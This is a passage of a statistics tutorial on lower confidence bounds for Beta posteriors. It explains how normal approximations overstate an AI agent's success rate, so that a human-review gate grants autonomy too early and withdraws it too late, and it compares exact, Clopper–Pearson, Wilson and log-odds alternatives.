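# Normal approximations to Beta posteriors in small samples: when the lower confidence bound misleads a safety gate

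## What does a safety gate ask of a lower confidence bound?

A safety gate is a rule that decides when an AI agent may act without a person approving each step. The agent starts under review, and the gate allows it to act autonomously once a statistic computed from its record of successes and failures passes a threshold. The statistic is often a lower confidence bound, a value that the agent's true success rate should exceed with a stated confidence. One way to compute this bound is to model the success rate with a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, and then approximate it with a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, which is easier to handle. With few trials or a success rate near 1, this approximation tends to put the bound too high, so the gate opens too early.

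Suppose people have reviewed 20 of an agent's actions and found all 20 right. The operator will let the agent act alone if its true success rate is at least the required rate of 95%. The true success rate is the share of successes the agent would show over an endless run of the same kind of task, which nobody ever observes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a gate in front of an agent's commands counts human approvals and stops requiring them once a clean record is long enough for the failure rate the operator tolerates.

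The agent's observed rate is 100%, comfortably above 95%. But an agent that has done one thing and got it right also has an observed rate of 100%, and so does an agent with 500 successes in 500 trials, and no operator would treat the three alike. What separates them is how easily a worse agent could have produced the same record:

| Record | Observed rate | Chance of this record at a true rate of 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
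|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 500 of 500 | 100% | practically zero | 7 in a trillion | 0.7% |

An agent that fails one time in ten has about a one-in-eight chance of completing 20 trials without a failure, so a clean record of that length can't rule out such an agent. A record of 500 clean trials effectively rules out that failure rate, but not a rate of one in a thousand. Taneja and Weber criticize the flat rule of "ten clean approvals" on similar grounds, because an agent that fails 25.9% of the time still has a 5% chance of ten successes in a row.

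### From a record to a distribution of belief

The percentages in the table come from the binomial distribution. It applies to trials with two outcomes, here success and failure, under three conditions: someone fixes the number of trials n in advance, the trials do not influence one another, and each has the same probability p of success. The probability of exactly s successes is then

P(s successes) = C(n, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ,

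where C(n, s) counts the ways of placing s successes among n trials. For a clean record, s equals n and the formula shrinks to pⁿ, so 0.9²⁰ gives the 12% above. Evaluations of language models commonly rest on the same model, with each benchmark question as one trial, as in Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Whether an agent's working day satisfies the three conditions is another matter, and often it does not.

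The binomial formula gives the probability of each possible record when p is known, but the operator knows the record and needs to infer p. Bayesian statistics does this by combining the formula and the record with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the operator believes about p before seeing any trials. The convenient prior for a success rate is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. When a = b = 1, the density is flat, and every success rate from 0 to 1 counts as equally plausible.

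To update, multiply the prior by the probability of the record. With s successes and f = n − s failures, the product is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ · pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ = pᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹,

which has the shape of a Beta density again. The result is the Beta posterior, Beta(a + s, b + f). Updating amounts to adding the successes to the first number and the failures to the second, so the prior behaves like a stock of earlier trials. In the polling example of Bayes Rules' *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a textbook chapter, a campaign manager starts from Beta(45, 55), finds 30 supporters among 50 voters and arrives at Beta(75, 75). The poll alone would suggest 60% support. The posterior has its centre at 50%, because the prior weighs as much as 100 voters.

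Two summaries of the posterior matter for everything that follows:

mean = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

variance = (a + s)(b + f) / [(a + b + n)² (a + b + n + 1)]

Under a flat prior, records with the same observed success rate of 100% have different posteriors if they have different numbers of trials. One success in one trial gives Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.236. Twenty successes in 20 trials give Beta(21, 1), with a mean of 0.955 and a standard deviation of 0.043, and 500 in 500 give Beta(501, 1), with a mean of 0.998 and a standard deviation of 0.002.

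The posterior mean is a best guess at p, and also the probability that the next trial succeeds, but it includes no margin for being wrong about p. For the agent with 20 successes in 20 trials, the mean is 95.5%, just above the required 95%. Under the same posterior, the probability that the true rate is 95% or more is only 66% (exactly 1 − 0.95²¹). An operator who compared only the mean with the required rate would hand over control with about one chance in three, by the operator's own reckoning, that the agent falls short.

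### The bound and its level

A lower bound, L(s, n), supplies that margin. It is calculated from the record and a confidence level, 1 − α. If α is 0.05, the true rate should lie at or above L with 95% confidence.

Taneja and Weber distinguish a confidence bound from a forecast, since the two are easy to confuse. For their ten approvals, 25.9% is the highest failure rate that the record cannot exclude at 95% confidence. Under a flat prior, the probability that the eleventh action fails is 1/12, or 8.3%. Both numbers are right, but a gate that guards against bad luck in the record needs the 25.9%.

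A safety gate uses a one-sided bound because it only needs to guard against the agent being worse than its record suggests. Statistical software, however, mostly returns two-sided intervals. A two-sided 95% interval usually leaves 2.5% of error on each side, so its lower end is a one-sided 97.5% bound. The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval gives a one-sided 95% bound. Under the normal approximation, the 95% bound subtracts 1.645 standard deviations (z = 1.645) and the 97.5% bound subtracts 1.96. The short Python example that Bowyer and colleagues give for evaluating a model returns two-sided 95% intervals, so an operator who copied the lower end into a gate would be running it at 97.5%, perhaps without knowing. That mistake makes the gate stricter than intended, whereas subtracting 1.645 standard deviations and reporting 97.5% confidence would overstate the confidence.

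### Coverage

A formula for a bound can bear the label "95%" and still fail to deliver it. The test is coverage: fix a true rate and a number of trials, repeat the whole series many times, compute the bound each time, and count how often it lies at or below the true rate. For binomial trials no simulation is necessary. Twenty trials can end in only 21 ways, from no successes to 20, and each has its own bound. The coverage at a true rate p is the total probability of the records whose bounds hold:

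coverage(p, n) = sum of C(n, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ over all s with L(s, n) ≤ p.

Because the records are whole-number counts, coverage changes in jumps as p changes. If p drops from just above L(20, 20) to just below it, the bound goes from covering p to missing it for every clean record. No ordinary formula can therefore cover p exactly 95% of the time at every p. Its coverage can only stay above 95% everywhere or fluctuate around 95%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes this fluctuation as "chaotic" for the standard normal-theory interval and reports that it is more persistent than statisticians had appreciated.

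Coverage also depends on the true rates considered. Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and averaged coverage over them, which is sensible for benchmarks that range from very hard to very easy. But for a gate with a required rate of 95%, the relevant true rates are a small part of that range, and coverage there can be poor even when the average is good.

### Confidence and credibility

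A "95% lower bound" on a true rate p can be either a confidence bound or a credible bound. A confidence bound comes from a procedure that, whatever p is, gives a value at or below p in at least 95% of repetitions. A credible bound is the 5% quantile of the Beta posterior, so given the prior and the observed record, p lies above it with 95% probability. *LiSA*, a guardrail system from 2026, scores its stored safety policies with a credible bound, using a lower quantile of the Beta posterior from a flat prior.

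A confidence level describes the procedure that produces a bound, not the particular bound it produces. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a contrived example. A procedure draws two observations from a continuous population and reports the interval containing all numbers if the first is larger, and the empty interval otherwise. It captures the true mean exactly half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But anyone who sees the reported interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean, so 50% doesn't describe their uncertainty. Real bounds are less extreme, but the same logic applies. Before the trials, there is a 95% chance that a 95% lower bound will not exceed the true value. Afterwards, it either exceeds the true value or doesn't, and the theory assigns no probability to either.

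Few people interpret a lower confidence bound correctly. Even well-educated people with long experience misread confidence intervals, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* argues that the trouble starts when numbers replace the formula, after which the interval's meaning becomes almost impossible to put into words.

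The confidence interpretation is less strange for a safety gate than for a scientist. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory, held that the user of an interval does not come to believe anything. In a passage that Morey and colleagues quote, he wrote that we "decide to behave as if we actually knew" that the true value lies inside. A gate only has to act, by switching review off or leaving it on, and an operator with hundreds of agents can reasonably demand that it switch wrongly no more than a known share of the time. An operator with a single agent may instead want the probability that this agent's success rate lies within the calculated limits. The statistician Arthur Bowley wanted that kind of probability when he asked Neyman whether the confidence was not a "confidence trick". Only a posterior provides it, and the result is only as good as the prior. If the prior matches the real spread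 of success rates among agents, credible bounds are right on average over that spread, though they may still fail too often at particular rates. Since nobody knows the spread for a new kind of agent, coverage near the required success rate is the safer yardstick for either sort of bound.

### The gate as a rule, and its two errors

The gate has a grant side and, in many designs, a withdrawal side:

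- Grant autonomous action when the lower bound on the success rate is above the required rate.
- Withdraw it when the lower bound on the failure rate is above a set limit.

The second bound comes from the same formula with successes and failures swapped. Requiring it to exceed, say, 10% is the same as requiring an upper bound on the success rate to fall below 90%. The gate therefore grants autonomy only on evidence that an agent isn't bad, and withdraws it only on evidence that the agent isn't acceptable. With few trials, neither condition is likely to be met, so the agent keeps its current status. Under a 10% limit, an agent whose true success rate falls from 97% to 92% after approval may keep its autonomy indefinitely. Some gap between the two levels is useful because it stops the gate from repeatedly granting and withdrawing autonomy, but an operator worried about such a decline can set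 a tighter limit or require less confidence for withdrawal.

A false approval occurs when the gate passes an agent whose true success rate is below the required rate. The bound's coverage limits how often this happens. Suppose the true rate is 93% and the required rate is 95%. The gate approves only if the bound is above 95%, so any bound that leads to approval is also above the true rate, which makes it a miss. Every false approval is therefore a miss, and a bound with at least 95% coverage at a true rate of 93% passes such an agent at most 5% of the time. Some misses are harmless, since a bound of 94% would be wrong about this agent but would not lead to approval. If coverage drops to 85%, the limit on false approvals rises to 15%, and the operator can't tell this from the formula's 95% label.

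The opposite error is to hold back an agent that does meet the required rate. When an inspector judges a lot of goods by a sample, an *acceptance sampling manual* calls the chance of accepting a bad lot the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A crude gate that requires 20 successes in 20 trials passes an agent with a true rate of 90% about 12% of the time, and holds back one with a true rate of 99% about 18% of the time. If the gate requires 500 successes in 500 trials, the 90% agent has almost no chance of passing, but the gate also holds back the 99% agent more than 99% of the time. A long test therefore has to allow some failures, and the bound determines how many.

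The 5% is also easy to misread when a gate screens many agents. Taneja and Weber warn that an operator with 100 separate lanes, each a class of action on one resource, should expect about five wrong approvals at 95% confidence. That is the worst case, in which every lane falls just short of the required rate, because lanes that meet the rate cannot be false approvals. The share of approved agents that fall short can also be much higher than 5%. If 900 of 1,000 candidates fall short and each has a 5% chance of being approved, 45 will be. If the gate also passes half of the 100 good ones, it approves 95 agents, and nearly half of them should still be under review.

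## Why does the normal approximation fail near 0 and 1?

A popular shortcut for the lower bound is the Beta posterior mean minus 1.65 standard deviations. It comes from code for ranking comments and products on websites, where an item with one perfect rating should not outrank one with hundreds of good ratings. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, proposed sorting items by a lower confidence bound (the Wilson bound) instead of the average, and reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg adopted the method.

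Davidson-Pilon, in *Probabilistic Programming and Bayesian Methods for Hackers Chapter 4*, takes a Bayesian route to the same end. The chapter starts from a uniform prior on the share of readers who would upvote a comment, updates it with the votes, and ranks comments by the 5% quantile of the posterior. Its code finds that quantile by drawing 20,000 random samples for each comment, which is too slow for a busy site, so the chapter also offers a formula. For u upvotes and d downvotes, with A = 1 + u and B = 1 + d, the approximate bound is

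A/(A + B) − 1.65 · √( AB / [(A + B)² (A + B + 1)] ).

This moment-matched normal bound replaces the Beta posterior with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, and 1.65 is the rounded value of z for 95%. The chapter's appendix justifies the replacement on the grounds that the exact calculation involves "a large sum". Miller (2014), in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, derives a more general formula using a Dirichlet posterior, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. It reduces to the same bound when there are only two possible ratings, worth 0 and 1. Miller says the method is not exact but expects it to work well in most cases.

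The normal approximation works well enough for ranking. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so an error that raises every score equally changes nothing, and an uneven error does little harm. One comment in Davidson-Pilon's data has 4,750 upvotes and 648 downvotes. The approximation gives it a score of 0.873, and gives a comment with 20 upvotes and no downvotes a score of 0.883. The exact quantiles are 0.872 and 0.867, so the approximation gets the order wrong and places one well-liked comment above another.

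A gate compares the bound with a fixed required success rate, so a large enough error in the bound can change the gate's decision. If the required rate is 88%, an agent with 20 successes in 20 trials passes with a bound of 0.883 and fails with a bound of 0.867.

Much larger errors can also go unnoticed in ranking code. In a version of the chapter for the TensorFlow Probability library, the code divides A by 1 + u, which is A itself, when it should divide by A + B. The mean is therefore 1 for every comment, and the bound for the comment with 648 downvotes is 0.993 instead of 0.873. The printed bounds all look plausible for a page of popular comments. A gate that reused the code with a required rate of 95% would approve an agent that had failed 12% of 5,398 trials.

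People sometimes use sorting formulas for gates. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a design for AI agents that share a memory, scores each agent's trustworthiness for "high-stakes gates" with the Wilson formula that Miller recommended for sorting.

### Three normal approximations

People use "normal approximation" for at least three different calculations, and after a clean record they give very different answers.

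The simplest is the Wald bound. It takes the observed rate p̂ = s/n and subtracts z estimated standard errors:

p̂ − z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ).

After a clean record, p̂ is 1, the estimated standard error is 0, and the lower bound is 100%, whether the agent has completed one trial or a thousand. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the same problem at 0, where a sample with no positive cases gets an interval from 0 to 0, even though a population with some positive cases can easily produce such a sample. Perfect records are common in practice, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that a language model may well get every question right in a small evaluation. Some comparisons of methods hide the problem because the researchers correct for it first. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, replace the Wald bound with the exact Clopper–Pearson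 bound whenever all trials have the same result. An operator who relies on such a comparison needs to make the same correction in the safety gate.

The Laplace approximation starts from the posterior instead. It places a normal curve at the posterior's peak and chooses the width so that the two log-densities have the same curvature there. This sounds more sophisticated than the Wald bound, but with a uniform prior it is the same thing. The posterior density is then proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, and its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

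s · ln p + f · ln(1 − p).

The slope is s/p − f/(1 − p), which is zero at p = s/n, so the peak lies at the observed rate. The second derivative is −s/p² − f/(1 − p)². At the peak, s = np̂ and f = n(1 − p̂), which turns it into

−n/p̂ − n/(1 − p̂) = −n / [p̂(1 − p̂)].

The variance of the matching normal curve is minus one divided by the second derivative of the log posterior density at its peak, which gives p̂(1 − p̂)/n. This is the square of the Wald standard error, so the two bounds agree for every record with at least one success and one failure. The derivation fails when the record has no failures. The density is then proportional to pⁿ, which rises all the way to p = 1. Its logarithm has a slope of n there instead of 0, so there is no rounded peak for a normal curve to match. Putting p̂ = 1 into the variance formula anyway gives zero width, as with the Wald bound.

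With a Beta(2, 2) prior, the Laplace bound equals the Wald bound for a record with one extra success and one extra failure, so the approximation has some width even after a clean record. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), the approximation does worse because the density after a clean record rises to infinity at p = 1.

The moment-matched bound uses the posterior's mean and standard deviation instead of its peak and curvature. It never has zero width, and Miller recommends it over the Wald interval for that reason. This is a real improvement, as a few records at the 95% level show:

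| Record | Wald bound (also Laplace, except for clean records) | Moment-matched normal bound | Exact posterior quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.867 |
| 97 of 100 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| 100 of 100 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.971 |

All the bounds in the last two columns come from a uniform prior. The moment-matched bound is much closer to the exact value than the Wald bound is, but it is too high in every row.

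Textbooks often allow the Wald interval once a sample contains at least 5 or 10 each of successes and failures. Brown and colleagues call common rules like this misleading. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021), which examined the errors on each side separately, recommends teaching a condition of more than 40 of each for a 95% interval. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 800 trials to accumulate 40 failures, and one that succeeds 99% of the time needs about 4,000.

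### Why the error has a direction

A normal curve is symmetric and unbounded, whereas the posterior of a good agent's success rate ends at 1, with most of its probability just below that limit and a long tail toward lower rates. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the moment-matched normal curve puts about 15% of its probability on success rates above 100%. Because its mean and standard deviation match the posterior's, it also puts too little probability on rates far below the mean, the region that determines the lower bound.

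Skewness, written γ, measures the lopsidedness. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and negative for one with a long left tail. For a posterior Beta(A, B),

γ = 2(B − A) · √(A + B + 1) / [ (A + B + 2) · √(AB) ].

For 20 successes in 20 trials, the posterior is Beta(21, 1) and its skewness γ is −1.74. As a clean record grows longer, γ approaches −2, so the posterior gets narrower but no more symmetric. Failures reduce the skewness. When they are rare and trials are many, its magnitude under a uniform prior is roughly 2/√(f + 1), where f is the number of failures, which gives 1 after three failures and 0.31 after 40. The normal approximation usually improves with more data, but it doesn't for an agent that never fails.

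To see what skewness does to a bound, start with the probability of falling below x standard deviations from the mean. For a normal distribution it is Φ(x). For a mildly skewed one, a better approximation is

Φ(x) − γ(x² − 1)φ(x)/6,

where φ is the normal density. Francis Edgeworth published expansions of this kind in 1907, and *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) remarks that they seem to have dropped out of the routine training of many applied statisticians. A quantile has to shift far enough to cancel the extra term. Dividing the term by the density φ(x) gives the size of the shift, γ(x² − 1)/6 standard deviations, known as the first Cornish–Fisher correction. A lower bound sits at x = −z, so for a posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

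exact bound ≈ μ − zσ + σγ(z² − 1)/6.

For a good agent, the skewness γ is negative, so at confidence levels above 84% (z > 1) the correction lowers the bound, and the shortcut without it is too high. The correction predicts the direction of the error well but its size only roughly. For 97 successes out of 100, it moves the bound from 0.929 to 0.924, against an exact 0.925. For 20 out of 20, it overshoots, moving the bound from 0.883 to 0.862 against an exact 0.867, because the formula assumes mild skewness and the posterior for a perfect record is strongly skewed.

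The factor z² − 1 also explains why the problem is easy to overlook in two-sided intervals. It is the same at z and −z, so skewness shifts both ends in the same direction, and one end misses too often while the other misses too rarely. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2021), in *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion*, work out the consequences for one-sided tests of an average, where no second end balances the first. For the same reason, Liu and Kott warn that a method with good two-sided results may do badly on one side.

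With 97 successes in 100 trials, for example, a moment-matched 90% interval runs from 0.929 to 0.992. It should leave out 5% of the posterior at each end, but it leaves out 6.8% below and 0.8% above. The total of 7.6% is less than the nominal 10%, so anyone checking only the total would call the interval cautious. But a safety gate uses only the lower bound, and the true success rate is more likely to be below that bound than the nominal 5% implies.

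The Wald bound has a further defect. A lucky record raises the observed rate and, near 1, shrinks the estimated standard error at the same time, so the bound gets a double lift. Liu and Kott give a correction by the statistician Peter Hall, which shifts the Wald bound by

(z²/3 + 1/6) · (1 − 2p̂)/n.

The Cornish–Fisher formula gives the same expression for the Jeffreys posterior. The posterior mean differs from p̂ by about (1 − 2p̂)/(2n), the skewness term adds (z² − 1)(1 − 2p̂)/(3n), and the sum is Hall's shift. Frequentist and Bayesian analyses therefore give the same correction to the Wald bound, at least to this order. In the sum, the factor multiplying (1 − 2p̂)/n is positive at every confidence level, so for success rates above one half the Wald bound is too high even when z is below 1. Hall's shift is still too small when there are no failures. At 95% it lowers the bound from 1 to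 about 1 − 1.07/n, while the exact posterior bound is close to 1 − 3/n.

### The clean record worked out

Clean records matter most to a gate with a high required rate and few trials, and they are simple enough to work out completely. With a uniform prior and n successes in n trials, the posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1). The probability that the success rate lies below p is pⁿ⁺¹, so the exact lower bound is

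L = α^(1/(n + 1)).

For 20 trials at 95%, this is 0.05 raised to the power 1/21, or 0.867.

The comparison with the shortcut is clearer for the failure rate, q = 1 − p. The posterior probability that q exceeds some value x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, which is close to e^(−nx) when n is large. That is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/n and a standard deviation also of 1/n. Setting e^(−nx) equal to α gives the true upper limit on the failure rate:

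x = ln(1/α)/n.

At 95% this is 3.00/n, the familiar "rule of three". The shortcut adds z standard deviations to the mean and gets

1/n + z/n = (1 + z)/n.

Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so n drops out when one compares them. Putting the shortcut's limit back into e^(−nx) gives its actual error rate, e^(−(1 + z)), which is the posterior probability that the agent fails more often than the limit allows:

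| Stated confidence | Shortcut's limit, times n | True limit, times n | Stated error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.645 | 2.996 | 5% | 7.1% |
| 97.5% | 2.960 | 3.689 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 99% | 3.326 | 4.605 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 99.9% | 4.090 | 6.908 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The last column can also be interpreted without a prior. An agent with a true failure rate of (1 + z)/n has a probability of about e^(−(1 + z)) of completing n trials without a failure. At a stated confidence of 99%, this probability is 3.6%.

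The normal approximation gets worse as the confidence level rises. At 95% the actual error rate is 1.4 times the stated one, and at 99.9% it is 17 times. An operator who raises the confidence level from 99% to 99.9% for a risky action expects to cut the error rate by a factor of ten, but with the approximation it falls only by about half. This happens because a normal tail falls off roughly like e^(−z²/2), so a few more standard deviations seem to exclude almost everything, while the exponential tail falls off only like e^(−x). At a stated error rate of one in a million, z is 4.75 and the actual rate is 0.3%, about 3,000 times the stated rate.

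At low confidence levels the shortcut errs in the opposite direction. It is almost right at 90%, with an actual error rate of 10.2%, and becomes too cautious slightly below that. This change happens at a higher level than the 84% suggested by the first correction, because the exponential distribution is too skewed for that correction to be accurate. Testing the formula only at 90% would therefore miss its errors at other levels.

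More clean trials barely reduce the actual error rate, which at the 95% level is 7.3% after 20 trials and 7.1% after 500. The gap between the bound and the exact value does shrink, from 0.016 to 0.0007. But the required rate usually rises with the amount of testing, and an operator who runs 500 trials probably wants to know about failure rates below 1%, where the smaller gap matters just as much.

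The error rate falls slowly as the number of failures grows. With many trials and three failures, it is 6.8% at the 95% level and 2.7% at the 99% level. With 40 failures, it is 5.8% and 1.6%. Even when a record satisfies the stricter rule for Wald intervals, the posterior is too skewed for the normal approximation to give an accurate 99% bound.

General theorems guarantee little about the accuracy of the normal approximation in small samples. The Berry–Esseen inequality limits how far the distribution of a standardized average can be from normal at a given sample size, even when the distribution's exact shape is unknown. Derumigny and colleagues applied the sharpest known version to one-sided tests, for data whose kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is at most 9. The limit on the approximation error stays larger than the test's error rate until the sample exceeds 593 observations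 at the 10% level, 2,375 at 5% and 59,389 at 1%. The approximation is often much better than this worst-case limit, but the theorem can't establish that it is safe to use in a small test of an agent, especially at a strict level.

### Why the gate also withdraws too late

The withdrawal side of the gate uses a lower limit on the failure rate. The normal approximation makes agents look safer than it should on this side, as it does on the grant side.

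The posterior of a rare failure rate has its long tail on the right, so its skewness γ is positive. When z exceeds 1, the correction σγ(z² − 1)/6 is then also positive, which means both limits from the normal approximation are too low. As a result, the gate grants autonomy too early, based on the upper limit, and withdraws it too late, based on the lower limit. For rare failures, the correction is about (z² − 1)/(3n) at either limit, regardless of the number of failures. This can be a large fraction of the lower limit, which is itself small.

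Suppose an approved agent has failed 3 times in 100 trials. With a uniform prior, the posterior of its failure rate is Beta(4, 98), with a mean of 3.9% and a standard deviation of 1.9%. The two methods give these 95% limits:

| Limit on the failure rate | Shortcut | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, for withdrawing autonomy | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Upper, for granting autonomy | 7.1% | 7.5% |

If the operator withdraws autonomy once the lower limit exceeds 1%, the exact calculation triggers the withdrawal but the normal approximation doesn't. Under the approximation, the agent keeps its autonomy until a fourth failure in the same 100 trials raises the limit to 1.4%.

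At stricter confidence levels, the normal approximation can disable the withdrawal rule when there are few failures. When failures are rare, the posterior mean is about (f + 1)/n and the standard deviation is about √(f + 1)/n, so the lower limit is positive only if f + 1 is greater than z². This requires at least two failures at 95% confidence, five at 99%, and nine at 99.9%. With fewer failures, the calculated limit is negative, and the rule cannot trigger however low the withdrawal level is. For example, an agent with 4 failures in 100 trials has an exact 99% lower limit of 1.3%, but the normal approximation puts it just below zero.

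A negative limit is easy to mistake for a harmless quirk, so a programmer might replace it with zero, as people often do with limits outside the possible range. Tests of the grant side of the gate would not reveal the problem, because a lower bound on the success rate is rarely negative there.

### Changing the scale

One fix is to apply the normal approximation to the log-odds of the success rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than to p itself. Log-odds range from minus infinity to infinity, so the normal distribution puts no probability on impossible values. Subtracting z standard deviations on this scale and converting the result back to a success rate gives a lower bound that always lies between 0 and 1.

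MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, showed that the Laplace approximation can be more accurate on a scale such as log-odds than on the probabilities themselves. MacKay was comparing statistical models, but the argument also applies to lower bounds. Switching to log-odds multiplies the posterior density by p(1 − p), because near 0 and 1 a small change in p is a large change in log-odds. For a posterior Beta(A, B), the density on the new scale is proportional to pᴬ(1 − p)ᴮ. This density has a rounded peak even after a clean record, when the density on the original scale has none.

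Bui (2024), in *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference*, gives the resulting normal curve explicitly:

mean = ln(A/B), variance = (A + B)/(AB).

For 20 successes in 20 trials, A is 21 and B is 1, so the normal approximation to the log-odds has mean ln 21 = 3.045 and standard deviation √(22/21) = 1.024. Subtracting 1.645 standard deviations gives log-odds of 1.361, or a success rate of 0.796. The exact bound is 0.867, and the original shortcut gives 0.883. The repaired bound is less accurate than the shortcut, but it is more cautious because it falls below the exact value.

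Bui considers the Laplace version inferior in many practical uses and also gives a version that matches the mean and variance of the log-odds. For the same record, this second version yields 0.811, which is better but still low. Bui's main application is training classifiers, where these approximations must take little compute and fit into larger calculations. Even there, Bui finds posteriors with small parameters harder to approximate, and a clean record under a uniform prior gives a posterior with B = 1.

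The two log-odds versions err on the side of caution for both withdrawing and granting. For 3 failures in 100, the Laplace version gives a lower limit of 1.7% on the failure rate and the moment-matched version gives 1.5%, against an exact 1.4%, so the gate withdraws slightly too readily. Their upper limits, 8.6% and 8.1%, are above the exact 7.5%, so the gate does not grant readily enough.

The Laplace version is too cautious, especially at high confidence levels. After a long record with no failures, its upper limit on the failure rate is about e^z/n. This gives 5.2/n at 95% confidence, against a true limit of 3.0/n, and 22/n at 99.9%, against 6.9/n. At 99.9%, an agent would therefore need about three times as many clean trials to reach the same limit as under the exact bound. The simpler logit interval in Liu and Kott's comparison uses the observed rate instead of posterior counts, so it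 is undefined after a clean record because the odds of a 100% success rate are infinite.

The log-odds scale is safer for an operator who must use a normal approximation, but few operators need one. The shortcut was originally meant to save time when a website had to score thousands of comments, whereas a gate scores one agent at a time. The exact quantile of a Beta posterior takes one call to a standard software library, as in the Python example by Bowyer and colleagues, and a pocket calculator is enough when the agent has a clean record.

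## How do the exact, Wilson and Jeffreys bounds work?

An exact posterior quantile avoids the normal approximation but still depends on a prior. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses no prior because it is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The Wilson bound also uses no prior and improves on the Wald bound by using a better standard error. The Jeffreys bound is a posterior quantile, like the uniform-prior bound of the previous section, but with a different prior.

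### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose an agent has succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. An agent with a true success rate of 75% has a 2.4% chance of doing at least that well, and one with a rate of 80% has a 6.9% chance. At 78.4% the chance is 5%, and at any lower rate it is smaller, so 78.4% is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at 95% confidence.

In general, if S is the number of successes in n trials, the bound after s successes is the value of p that solves

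P(S ≥ s) = sum of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over k from s to n = α.

With no successes at all, the bound is 0. For most records the equation has no simple solution, and Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, supplied charts for finding the limits. Software now finds them from a Beta distribution. To see where that distribution comes from, simulate each trial by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a success if the number is at most p. There are s or more successes exactly when the s-th smallest of the n numbers is at most p. That number follows a Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution, so with f = n − s failures,

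L = the α-quantile of Beta(s, f + 1).

A uniform prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, giving the posterior Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Bowyer and colleagues describe the Clopper–Pearson interval as the credible interval with the uniform prior removed, but the lower bound removes only the imaginary success. It therefore comes from Beta(s, f + 1) and is always a little lower than the uniform-prior bound.

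After a clean record, P(S ≥ n) is just pⁿ, and the bound is

L = α^(1/n).

For 20 trials at 95% this is 0.05 raised to the power 1/20, or 0.861.

The exact bound's coverage never falls below the stated level. MIT's course notes *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) prove this for the two-sided interval, and the one-sided proof is shorter. The bound rises with the number of successes. For an agent with true rate p, let m be the smallest number of successes that gives a bound above p. The bound misses, meaning it exceeds p, only if the agent achieves m or more successes. An agent whose true rate equalled the bound for m successes would do that with probability α, by construction. This agent's true rate is lower, so its probability is below α. If no number of successes gives a bound above p, the bound cannot miss.

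Statisticians call the method "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution, but its coverage is not exactly 95%. The MIT notes instead use "secure" for a method whose coverage is at least the stated level, and "precise" for one whose coverage always equals it. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on the guarantee, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra interval length and sample size that result. In a safety gate, a good agent would therefore need more reviewed trials before it gets autonomy.

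The rule of three follows from the formula for a clean record. Since α^(1/n) equals e^(−ln(1/α)/n), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x for small x,

L ≈ 1 − ln(1/α)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or 2.996, so after n clean trials the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The previous section derived the same limit from a uniform prior and a long record, but this derivation needs no prior. The rule is slightly cautious because e^(−x) is always larger than 1 − x. It gives a limit of 15% for 20 trials, where the exact limit is 13.9%, and 3% for 100 trials, where the exact limit is 2.95%. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives 3.69/n for two-sided 95% intervals, which allow only a 2.5% error probability on each side.

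### The Wilson bound

The Wilson bound also comes from testing every candidate rate, but the test uses a normal curve in place of the binomial distribution. It calculates the standard error from the candidate rate, rather than from the observed rate as the Wald bound does. For a candidate rate of 90% and 20 trials, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 0.067, whatever the agent's observed rate.

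A candidate p is at the edge of rejection when the observed rate p̂ lies exactly z of these standard errors above it:

p̂ − p = z · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

Squaring both sides and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation,

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0.

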